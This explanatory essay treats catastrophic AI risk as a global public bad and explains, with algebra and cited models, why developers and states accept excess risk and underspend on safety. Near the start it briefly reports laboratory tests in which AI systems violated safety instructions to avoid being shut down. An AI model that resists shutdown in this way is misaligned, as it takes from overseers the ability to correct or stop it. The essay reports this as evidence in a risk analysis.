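# Why countries and companies may accept more catastrophic AI risk than is best for the world

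## Catastrophic AI risk as a global public bad

Advanced AI may bring very large gains, but many AI researchers think it also carries some chance of a catastrophe that would reach every country. Economists call such a harm, which no country can keep out, a global public bad. A country or company that builds advanced AI keeps much of the gain but bears only part of the loss, so economists expect it to accept more risk than is best for the world. They have reasoned the same way about pollution for a century.

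### Loss of control and mass-casualty misuse

Two kinds of catastrophe matter most for this argument. One is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. More than 100 independent experts wrote the report, using evidence from before December 2025. They judged that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. By July 2026, the 40 scientists and other experts behind the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) still knew of no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. They cited laboratory tests in which AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

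The other kind is mass-casualty misuse, in which a person or group uses AI to make a weapon they could not have made without it. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The physical work can already be fairly cheap. Researchers once assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000 in roughly six months. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, recounts the case in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) and argues that language models now lower the knowledge barrier as well.

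Borders do little against either danger, because a pathogen travels with its hosts and software that has escaped control can run on computers in any country. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes, the risk from misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from what people want) falls on all actors regardless of who develops the system first. People on both sides of the geopolitical divide share this concern. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, also centres its definition of catastrophic and existential risk on loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It adds that the conditions that could trigger such an event remain poorly understood.

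Leigh cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that asked 2,778 published AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the probability of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, even assuming that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. Because these estimates are so uniform, they may reflect the experts' general worry more than their assessment of any particular risk. All such figures are judgments, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. The argument about excess risk requires only that the chance of catastrophe is real and that someone's choices affect it, so it does not depend on any one of these figures.

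### A factory upstream of a town

Suppose a factory releases waste into a river, and a town downstream loses its fishing and pays more for clean water. The town's loss is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it.

The factory's owner can run up to four shifts. The first brings a profit of $8 million a year, the second adds $6 million, the third $4 million and the fourth $2 million, while each shift does $5 million of damage downstream. The owner runs all four because even the fourth is profitable. The factory then earns $20 million and costs the town $20 million, so the valley as a whole gains nothing. With two shifts, the factory would earn $14 million and do $10 million of damage, leaving the valley $4 million better off.

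An imaginary *planner*, who adds up the gains and losses of everyone affected regardless of who gets which, would choose two shifts. Economists use the planner as a benchmark and are not proposing that anyone should hold such power. The planner does not close the factory, because the first two shifts are worth their damage. Similarly, the *global optimum* for AI is the level of risk that a planner counting everyone in the world would choose, and it need not be zero.

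If the owner moved into the town and personally suffered a fifth of the damage, each shift would cost the owner $1 million in damage, and the fourth would still be profitable. If the owner bore half the damage, the fourth shift would stop but the third would continue. AI developers are in roughly this position. They too would lose a great deal in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful, but their loss is only part of the total.

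The valley's problem has a fairly simple solution. A government with authority over both the factory and the town can charge the owner $5 million per shift, and the owner will then choose to stop at two shifts.

### What changes when the harm is global

AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, noted in a blog post that governments supply public goods fairly well at home, but no global government can impose laws on countries and enforce them. In practice, a state that exposes the rest of the world to too much risk answers to its own voters or rulers and faces whatever pressure other states can apply.

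A good is public when it is non-rival, so that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, so that nobody can shut others out of it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as worldwide examples. Ocean fish stocks and satellite networks are not public goods, because a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the others and the owners of a satellite network can refuse access.

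A public bad is also non-rival and non-excludable, but it harms people instead of benefiting them. If an engineered pandemic kills people in Chile, Norway is no safer for it, and neither country can pay to be left out. The popular comparison with an overgrazed commons therefore fits poorly. One commenter on the LessWrong discussion *x risks are a tragedies of the commons* objected that the usual cure for a commons problem is to appoint an owner or curator who sets limits on use. That can work for a pasture, which an owner can fence, but nobody can divide the world's safety into shares and exclude others from them.

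A non-excludable harm can still affect some countries more than others. Rich countries might cope with a pandemic better than poor ones, and the UN panel expects AI risks in general to fall unevenly across populations and countries.

The gains from AI, by contrast, are largely excludable. A company can charge for its models, and a government can restrict the export of chips. According to the United Nations panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Some benefits do spread, as when a new medicine reaches patients everywhere. But a developer can keep much of the gain for itself, while it cannot confine the harm to itself.

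Each country decides for itself, so the outcome depends on the combination of their choices. Suppose each of two countries can buy a safety measure that costs it 3 and, by lowering the chance of catastrophe, is worth 2 to it and 2 to its neighbour. Whatever its neighbour does, a country that buys the measure pays 3 for a benefit to itself of 2, so neither country buys. If both bought, each would pay 3 and receive 4, but neither can bring that about alone. Economists call the outcome in which neither buys an *equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be worse for every party than another possible outcome, as it is here.

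Blomquist and colleagues describe the same free-riding among companies and research institutions as well as states, because each can benefit from the others' spending on safety without sharing the cost. But a country will pay for a safety measure alone if it gains enough from it. If the measure were worth 4 to the country that buys it, that country would go ahead alone and its neighbour would be protected for free. The economist Mancur Olson called actors with enough at stake to do this a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might sometimes act this way in AI safety. A large country has more reason to prevent a worldwide harm because it bears more of it.

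In the river example, a town can measure last year's damage and set the charge accordingly. With catastrophic AI risk, someone has to decide how much risk to accept before there is any damage to measure. Bostrom (2002) pointed out in *Existential Risks* that trial and error is useless against a disaster that would end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects.

### Stated and implied risk tolerance

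*Risk tolerance* is the highest probability of catastrophe that a decision-maker will accept for a given gain. It should be stated together with that gain, because someone who would take a 1% risk for a cure for cancer might refuse the same risk for a better search engine.

A decision-maker may state how much risk it will tolerate. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. The UN panel observed that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds the developers set for themselves. Such a threshold counts as a stated tolerance only to the extent that it can be translated into a probability of catastrophe.

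Behaviour may also imply a risk tolerance. Economists infer attitudes to danger from behaviour when they estimate the value of a statistical life, as Leigh explains in the Australian Treasury lecture. If people will pay $5,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the implied value of a life is 1,000 times that, or $5 million, whatever figure they would give if asked. Similarly, a company that releases a system it believes has a 2% chance of causing catastrophe shows that it will tolerate at least that much risk for the gain it expects.

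A company's conduct is an uncertain guide to how much risk it is willing to accept, because its conduct also depends on how large it believes the risk is. A developer that goes ahead thinking the risk is one in a thousand, when it is really one in twenty, has misjudged the risk and hasn't shown that it would knowingly accept a 5% chance of catastrophe. It is hard to tell from outside whether a developer has misjudged a risk, which calls for better evidence, or has knowingly accepted it, which calls for better incentives. Conduct also depends on what others are expected to do. A government that would never take a gamble in isolation may take it when it thinks a hostile state is about to, and its behaviour can then reflect its fears as much as its tolerance for risk.

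### How the public-good framing reached AI

The idea starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper. He called reducing existential risk a global public good, which markets may therefore undersupply. He also argued that national action would often fail, because even if most countries banned a destructive technology, a few less scrupulous ones could still develop it. AI was one of many risks he listed, along with nuclear war and asteroids, and he included a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) among the possible causes of extinction. Yet he also wanted superintelligence early, because he thought it would help against the other dangers.

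The 2016 post from AI Impacts dealt with AI alone. It took over a scheme from *Why Cooperate?*, a book by the economist Scott Barrett, who sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. Defence against an asteroid needs a single best effort, and some country will probably find it worth making. Disease eradication depends on the weakest link, and climate protection on the total effort of all countries. Nuclear non-proliferation depends on mutual restraint, that is, on countries not doing something they are tempted to do. (A fifth type, agreement on common standards, seldom needs enforcing.)

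Applying the scheme to superintelligence gave mixed results. The technical work of making such a system safe resembled asteroid defence, so governments would probably make a substantial attempt at it if no race got in the way. Preventing one country from seizing the benefits for itself resembled non-proliferation. The post's conclusion there was less optimistic, because fear of a rival's success could set off a race that put speed before safety. The analysis assumed that governments would lead development, which was not the case in 2016 and is still a poor description of the industry.

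In 2024, international statements began to describe AI safety as a "global public good". A Chinese report on the idea appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. In September, a group of prominent AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and called on the world "to recognize AI safety as a global public good". Blomquist and colleagues compared these texts and two others in March 2025 and found that the signatories disagreed about what the good was. Some meant safety protocols, while others meant scientific knowledge or the capacity to govern.

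They are cautious about the framing. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few developers and states that create the danger may feel less responsible for it. Safety research is also hard to share freely when the same results make systems more capable. Developing countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their access to the technology.

The worry about diluted responsibility is a reason to call catastrophic AI risk a public bad. The change is formally neutral, since the absence of a public bad is a public good, but "public bad" directs attention to whoever is causing the harm, while "public good" suggests that everyone should contribute. Blomquist and colleagues discuss best efforts, weakest links and total effort, but leave out mutual restraint, the category on which the 2016 post based its conclusion. It is hard to analyze excess risk without that category, because a developer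 that takes too large a gamble is adding to the risk, not just failing to help reduce it.

### Harm to others and rivalry

Excess risk has two separate sources, which discussions of an "AI race" tend to treat as one. The first is the externality. Even a single developer with no competitors, no time pressure and an accurate view of the danger will take more risk than is best for the world if it keeps most of the gain and bears only a small part of the harm.

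*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts rivalry with the textbook externality, in which a third party bears the whole cost. In an AI race, a catastrophe would strike all the racers too. But if one racer holds back, a rival may take the gamble instead, leaving the first racer exposed to the same risk and without the prize. A racer may therefore press on even when its own potential losses would be reason enough to stop if it had no rivals.

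The evidence that this pressure operates today is mostly testimony. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* named race pressure and first-mover advantage as factors that enable the most severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of risk management. Neither finding measures how much risk the pressure adds.

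The two sources often occur together and make each other worse, but fixing one may not fix the other. Even if all the leading developers kept a truce perfectly and the race ended, each would still be deciding for eight billion people while counting mainly its own gains and losses. A country could correct that problem among its own companies by making them pay for every harm they might do abroad, but it would still have to watch what its rivals were building.

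## Captured benefits against a share of the harm

Suppose that only one country can build a powerful AI system, so rivalry plays no part. We can then use a little algebra to predict how much excess risk the country will accept. The prediction is different for deciding whether to build the system than for deciding how much to spend on making it safe.

### Whether to build

Let B be the world's total gain if the system works as hoped, and H the world's total loss if it causes a catastrophe, both compared with not building it. The country receives a fraction b of the gain, which is its *benefit share*, and suffers a fraction h of the loss, its *harm share*. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the gain arrives with probability 1 − p. The country expects to come out ahead, and so builds, if

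(1 − p)bB ≥ phH

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)hH gives

p/(1 − p) ≤ (b/h) × (B/H)

The left-hand side is the odds of catastrophe, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. A planner who counts everyone's benefits and harms has b = 1 and h = 1, and will accept odds up to B/H. The country will accept odds b/h times as high.

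Suppose B = 1 and H = 99, so a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good. The planner accepts odds of 1 to 99, or a 1% probability of catastrophe. A country with 30% of the benefit and 4% of the harm has a b/h of 7.5, so it accepts odds of 7.5 to 99, or a probability of about 7%.

If the true risk is 3%, the country goes ahead. Its expected gain is 0.97 × 0.30, or 0.29, and its expected loss is 0.03 × 0.04 × 99, or 0.12, so the project is worth 0.17 to it. The world as a whole expects to gain 0.97 and lose 2.97, so the project is worth −2 to the world. The country counted its own people's losses in full but left out the 96% of the harm and the 70% of the benefit that go to everyone else.

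The value of 99 for H is only illustrative, and its real size depends on what lives and the future are worth. The ratio b/h is the same whatever H is. But it compares the odds of catastrophe that the country and the planner would accept, and a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the risks are small. If a catastrophe were only as bad as success is good, the planner would accept a 50% risk and the country about 88%, which is less than twice as much.

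### Gain per head

If a catastrophe would hurt people everywhere equally, a country's share of the harm is its share of the world's population, and b/h is the country's gain per head divided by the world's gain per head. In the example, the country's average citizen gains 7.5 times as much from success as the average person in the world but faces the same danger, so it makes sense that they would accept more risk.

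If everyone in the world gained equally, b would equal h, and a country of any size would accept the same 1% risk as the planner, even if it cared nothing for foreigners. A country of 10 million people, for example, would bear only about 0.1% of the harm but also get only about 0.1% of the benefit, so its limit would still be 1%. A country accepts more risk than the planner when its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the harm. A country that gained less per head than the rest of the world would be more cautious than the planner, which matters when much of the benefit flows abroad.

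The United States had 342.6 million people in July 2026, out of 8.2 billion in the world, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). China had 1,404.9 million at the end of 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The table applies these populations to the example, assuming that whichever country builds the system captures 30% of the gain, though nobody knows what the true share would be.

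| Decision-maker | Harm share | Highest risk accepted with 30% of the gain | Benefit share at which the limit would be 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| China | 17.1% | 1.7% | 17.1% |

China's limit is much closer to the planner's because it would divide the same prize among four times as many people. The calculation does not depend on the two countries' political systems or attitudes to danger.

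### How much to spend on safety

Now suppose the country is going to build the system and has to decide how much safety work to do first. With no safety work the risk is p₀. Each unit of work costs c, and x units reduce the risk to

p = p₀ · exp(−kx)

where k measures how effective the work is. With this curve, each further unit removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains, for example half of it. The economist Charles Jones uses a similar curve in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

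The country pays cx for safety and expects to lose phH in a catastrophe, and it wants the total to be as small as possible. One more unit of work costs c and reduces the expected loss by about khHp. The country keeps buying until these are equal, which leaves a risk of

p = c/(khH)

The planner counts all of the harm, so h is 1 and the planner would leave a risk of c/(kH). The country therefore leaves 1/h times as much risk as is best for the world. A country that bears 4% of the harm would leave 25 times as much. The multiple is about 24 for the United States and about 6 for China.

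Suppose H is still 99, the risk starts at 10%, and each halving of the risk costs about 0.07, or 7% of the world's total gain from the system. The country pays for two halvings, which bring the risk down to 2.5%. It stops there because a third would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.05, less than the halving costs. But the third halving would be worth 1.24 to the world, about 18 times its cost. The planner would continue until the risk was 0.1%.

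The planner spends only about 3.3 times as much as the country to reach a risk 25 times lower. This makes it hard to judge a safety budget by its size. A developer that spends about a third of the ideal amount can truthfully report cutting the risk by three-quarters, even though removing 96% of the remaining risk would still be worth the cost to the world.

The country also could not profitably meet the planner's standard by itself, because reducing the risk to 0.1% would cost about 0.46 and the country's whole share of the gain is 0.30. But the world would have a net gain of 0.44 if someone built the system to that standard, and a net loss of 1.6 if the country built it and reduced the risk only to 2.5%.

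### Why an even spread of gains does not fix safety spending

The benefit share b does not appear in the formula for safety spending, because a country pays for all of its own safety work while other countries receive most of the protection. The share matters when a country decides whether to build, because a country that doesn't build loses only a fraction b of the total gain forgone.

In both decisions, the excess is the country's share of the cost of caution divided by its share of the harm. This is 0.30/0.04, or 7.5, for the decision to build and 1/0.04, or 25, for the decision about safety work. Spreading the gains evenly would reduce the first ratio to 1 but leave the second at 25. The second would fall to 1 if other countries paid 96% of the cost of safety work.

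Strictly, the formula for safety spending should also count the gain that a catastrophe would destroy. Counting it gives the country slightly more to lose and lowers the multiple in the example from 25 to 23.5. But if everyone gained equally, the multiple would be exactly 25 again, so equal gains still wouldn't be enough.

Some safety measures consist mainly of waiting. If a country postpones a release by six months so that outsiders can study the system, much of the loss comes from people everywhere getting the benefits later, and the country's share of that loss is roughly its share of the benefits. The excess is then closer to 7.5 than to 25. A self-interested developer with no rival to worry about should therefore be closer to the global optimum on when it releases a system than on how much it spends on testing.

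The multiple of 25 applies only to the risk that money can remove, and money may not be able to remove all of it. Jones's curve levels off, and in his baseline case half the risk remains however much people spend. If the same were true in the example, the planner would end with a risk of 5.1% and the country with 7.5%. The country would still leave 25 times as much of the removable risk, but its total risk would be only about one and a half times the planner's.

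The other limit is that a country with a small enough share of the harm spends nothing on safety, so the risk stays at its starting level. In the example, this happens to any country with less than 1% of the world's population, or about 82 million people.

The cutoff could be much higher. Jones's model describes a group that bears all of the harm and pays the full cost of safety. His rule of thumb is that the group should spend something if the effectiveness of spending, multiplied by what the group would pay to eliminate the removable risk, is greater than 1. In his baseline, this product is about 3. If the group is the whole world and one country of average income acts alone, the product is multiplied by that country's share of the world's population. It is then below 1 for any country with less than a third of the world's people, which is every country. So in a case where Jones would have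 the world spend 15.8% of its income each year for a decade, a typical country acting alone would spend nothing. Jones does not divide the group this way, but he ends by noting that the actions of AI labs have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

### Samuelson's condition

The result for safety spending is a special case of a rule for public goods that Paul Samuelson set out in 1954 in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". The paper gave mathematical form to ideas that he traced to earlier Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. Someone buying an ordinary good such as bread compares the price of another loaf with what it is worth to them. One unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so society should keep adding units until the cost of another equals the sum of what it is worth to each person.

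In the AI example, another unit of safety work is worth khHp to a country with harm share h. The harm shares of all countries add up to 1, so the unit is worth kHp to all countries together. The planner sets kHp equal to c, but a country acting alone uses khHp instead.

The closest published parallel is in climate economics. *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (Kotchen 2016) models countries whose emissions create a global public bad. In the efficient outcome, every country cuts emissions until avoiding another ton would cost as much as the damage that ton does worldwide. In equilibrium, each country cuts only until the cost equals the damage at home. The US government's central estimate of the worldwide damage was then $40 per ton, of which about $4.24 fell on the United States. A US government that counted only domestic damage would therefore have rejected a cut costing $10 per ton, even though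 the cut was worth four times that to the world.

Kotchen notes that a country still limits its emissions somewhat because, unlike a single driver or factory, it bears some of the damage they cause. In the AI example, bearing 4% of the harm is enough to make halving the risk twice worthwhile.

A large country's self-interest alone can justify spending a lot to prevent catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount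 heavily because the benefit comes later. This gives a benefit of $646 billion, so the package would be worth its cost even if only American lives counted.

Shulman and Thornley then imagine a measure with the same effect that costs $1 trillion. The United States would refuse to buy it alone, but a coalition that split the bill would find it worthwhile. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so if every life had the value they give an American one, the same reduction in risk would be worth roughly $16 trillion to the world. (Poorer countries use lower values, which would reduce the total.) Any measure priced between $646 billion and $16 trillion would then be worth buying for the world as a whole, but not for the United States alone. A country with a fifth of the American population would get about $130 billion in benefits, and would turn down even the original package.

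Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if only its own citizens' interests count. If they are right, part of today's excess risk comes from the government underprotecting its own citizens rather than from an externality. The formulas above describe a government that protects its own people as much as the costs and benefits justify. A real government may do less because voters give the issue little attention or because the benefits of prevention are invisible.

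### What the results assume

Both derivations assume that the probability of catastrophe is known. An insurer can work out from long records that about 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, but, as Leigh points out in his Australian Treasury lecture, no such records exist for dangers that could cause human extinction. A country or a planner may therefore misjudge the risk. Better evidence would correct that mistake, but the country would still accept odds 7.5 times as high as the planner would.

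Using population shares assumes that a catastrophe harms everyone equally. Shulman and Thornley make the same assumption when they give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in a global catastrophe. That assumption is reasonable for extinction, which kills everyone, but less so for a pandemic. A country's share also depends on how one measures harm. In the climate estimates that Kotchen uses, damage is roughly proportional to the size of each economy, and the US share is about 10.6%, more than twice its share of the world's population. With that share, the United States would accept a risk of about 2.8% in the example, and it would leave about 9 times the optimal risk when deciding how much safety work to do.

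Another assumption is that governments care only about their own citizens, which has not always been true in climate policy. By 2016 at least ten countries, including the United States, Germany and Mexico, had begun to count worldwide damage when they assessed regulations, although critics objected that American cost-benefit analysis had traditionally focused on domestic effects. US government guidance issued in 2023 allowed agencies to count some effects on foreigners living abroad, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes, but the government withdrew the guidance in January 2025.

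Even a little concern for foreigners makes a large difference, because there are so many of them. If the country in the example gives each foreigner a tenth of the weight it gives a citizen, its effective harm share rises from 4% to 13.6% and its effective benefit share from 30% to 37%. The highest risk it will accept falls from 7% to 2.7%, and the risk it leaves after safety work falls from 25 times the optimum to about 7 times.

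Finally, the country has no rival that would build if it decided not to, or overtake it if it spent an extra year on safety. Currie (2026) notes in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* that much of the earlier economic work on AI risk simplifies further and considers only what a benevolent planner would do.

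## How much risk the world as a whole should accept

The planner in the previous section's example accepted a 1% risk only because the example set the loss from a catastrophe at 99 times the gain from success. Estimating a realistic ratio means comparing the value of being richer, or of living longer, with the value of being alive at all. Researchers who have tried this put the acceptable risk anywhere from under 1% to 97%, depending mostly on which benefits they expect from AI and whose lives they count.

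### Higher incomes against a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks whether a planner should adopt an AI that makes everyone richer but carries a one-time risk of human extinction when it is adopted. Consumption per person grows by 2% a year without the AI and by 10% a year with it.

Jones values a year of life at $250,000, about six times what an average American consumes in a year. The planner therefore counts a year at today's living standard as 6 and death as 0.

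The planner also needs to know how much better life gets as people grow richer. Economists describe this with a parameter, γ (gamma), that measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the value of a year of life can rise from 6 towards a ceiling of 7. If γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5.

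The last step is to add up welfare over all future years, counting later years somewhat less. With γ at 2, the total comes to 325 without the AI and about 342 with it. The planner should adopt the AI if

(1 − p) × 342 > 325

which holds as long as the risk is below 4.9%. In the notation of the previous section, B is about 17 and H is 325, so a catastrophe is about 20 times as bad as success is good. At that ratio, the country with 30% of the benefit and 4% of the harm would accept a risk of about 28%.

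The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept for three values of γ and three versions of what the AI delivers.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is close to 1, the planner will accept a one-in-three risk to the world's survival in exchange for faster growth. When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post that proposes changes to the model, puts the measured value of γ at around 1.5. With that value, Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 10% when growth is 10%.

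Longer lives justify accepting much more risk than higher incomes do. An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. The last column shows the case where it cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The ceiling on consumption does not limit the value of these extra years, and a planner can weigh them directly against the years of life that extinction would take away. People who expect AI to bring mainly cheaper goods should therefore be far more cautious than those who expect much longer lives.

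The results are also sensitive to the size of the danger. In a simpler version of the model, the planner chooses how many years to run the AI, and each year of use adds 10% to consumption but carries some chance of extinction. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 6% of consumption in the first year, which is less than the 10% gained. With γ at 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If the yearly chance is 2%, the first year's expected loss rises to 12%, and the planner never starts. Jones says he made up both probabilities, and nobody today could tell whether the yearly chance is 1% or 2%.

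Jones leaves out the option of waiting while the technology becomes safer. Houlden's extension of the model, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, adds that option. Its results, corrected for a coding error in August 2025, show that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### What a safer system is worth

In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much to pay to make it less dangerous. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average output per head ($85,000). If the risk lies 10 to 20 years ahead, spending 5–10% of income every year to remove it could be reasonable.

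Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in 2020 by limiting their economic activity, and many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount. Another weakness of the comparison is that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that a country paying to prevent extinction cannot keep the protection for itself in the same way. The response to Covid is therefore better evidence of what people will pay for their own safety than for everyone's.

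How much to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over a decade. It is pessimistic about the effect of spending, since spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk only to 0.75%. Even so, the best policy is to spend the 15.8% of income a year mentioned in the previous section, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best share is still 8.3%.

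Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Fewer than 2% of the simulations fell in between, so when any spending was worthwhile in this model, the best level was nearly always at least 1% of GDP. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10%, which is closer to what AI researchers say in surveys, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations where the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

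These percentages depend on the input ranges Jones picked, so a third of the simulations coming out at zero does not mean a one-in-three chance that safety spending is pointless. The least certain input is how much risk a dollar removes. On Jones's baseline, $400 billion of American spending would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect each dollar of their package, which also covers pandemics and nuclear war, to reduce risk by at least 20 times as much. Nobody has measured which estimate is closer for AI. In slides from August 2025, Jones settles on a more modest third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, which he says is straightforward to justify.

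### What governments actually pay

Governments have already paid to reduce one such danger, an asteroid impact. An asteroid could destroy a city or, much less probably, civilization, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission showed that it could push one off course. Chevalier uses the cost of reducing this danger to estimate how much the United States implicitly valued its citizens' lives. She guesses that the whole effort halved the danger, which lowered the chance of an impact devastating the country over ten years by about 12 in a million. Across 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives on average. The effort cost at most about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest.

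The estimate depends on a guess about how much the programme achieved, and Chevalier notes that less favourable assumptions would raise the implied value. But because the gap is tenfold, the estimate could be far off and a gap would still remain. Ignoring foreigners cannot explain the gap, because the calculation counts only American lives. Public hostility does not explain it either, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

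The United States similarly spends too little on preventing catastrophes in general. Using published estimates, Shulman and Thornley put an average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster at about 1% over the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Their package would bring the United States $646 billion in benefits, about $517 billion of which would go to Americans already alive. That estimate uses cautious inputs, including a reduction in risk of only 0.1 percentage points. Their best guess is 0.5 points. With that guess and the government's usual values for a life and for future benefits, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

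Most of the money in the package is for defence against pandemics, and at most about $10 billion over the decade is for AI safety and governance. The AI part would need to reduce risk by much less than the whole package to be worth its cost. On their cautious figures, $10 billion is worth paying for American lives alone if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. By comparison, the government grants for AI safety research that they call a promising step came to $20 million. A government that served only its own citizens would spend far more than that.

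It is less clear why governments spend so little. Chevalier suggests that voters may see extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge. The probability is harder to judge for AI than for asteroids, whose orbits astronomers can calculate, because nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of a future AI system. She notes that the US budgets for 2026 maintained spending on asteroid defence but cut spending on AI risk.

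*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that someone who comes to believe extinction is likely should become more impatient and invest less in anything whose benefits come later, including prevention. People care less about the future partly because they may not live to see it. Having children offsets this, since something of a parent lives on, but nobody's children would survive extinction. In Jones's calculation, by contrast, doubling the initial risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending on prevention from 15.8% of GDP to 23.2%. The results differ because Growiec and Prettner treat extinction as a constant background danger, while in Jones's model spending reduces the danger. Growiec and Prettner's argument therefore applies best to someone who is deciding whether to pay for protection against AI but expects a nuclear war anyway.

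### Counting people who are not yet born

All the figures for safety spending so far leave out future generations. If Jones adds one generation the same size as today's population, the best spending level in his baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Many philosophers would add far more generations, since humanity could last for millions of years.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not fully act on the view that it would be an overwhelming loss for future people never to exist. On that view, almost any sacrifice today is worthwhile for a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction. A government that believed this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents had trained to rebuild civilization, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would prevent almost as much existential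 risk, and that people alive today would agree to it. Their argument is about what democracies will accept, and it leaves open whether a planner who counted everyone should count future people.

Giving more weight to the future can either raise or lower the risk worth accepting to build the AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, when Jones lowers the discount rate to almost zero, the planner with γ at 2 accepts only a 3.1% risk for infinite consumption, down from 7.1%, because a longer future is at stake. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the same planner accepts a 91% risk, because every later generation would live longer, and with so little discounting those generations count for a great deal. This second result depends on the assumption that without the AI, people would keep dying at today's rate forever. A civilization with a very long future would have time to find cures some other way,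 or to build the AI later when it was safer.

### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for moving fairly quickly because about 170,000 people die every day, and delaying any technology that could have saved them also has victims. In 2002 he had described reducing existential risk as a global public good, but here he considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease, who may be right to accept dangerous surgery because the disease will be fatal anyway.

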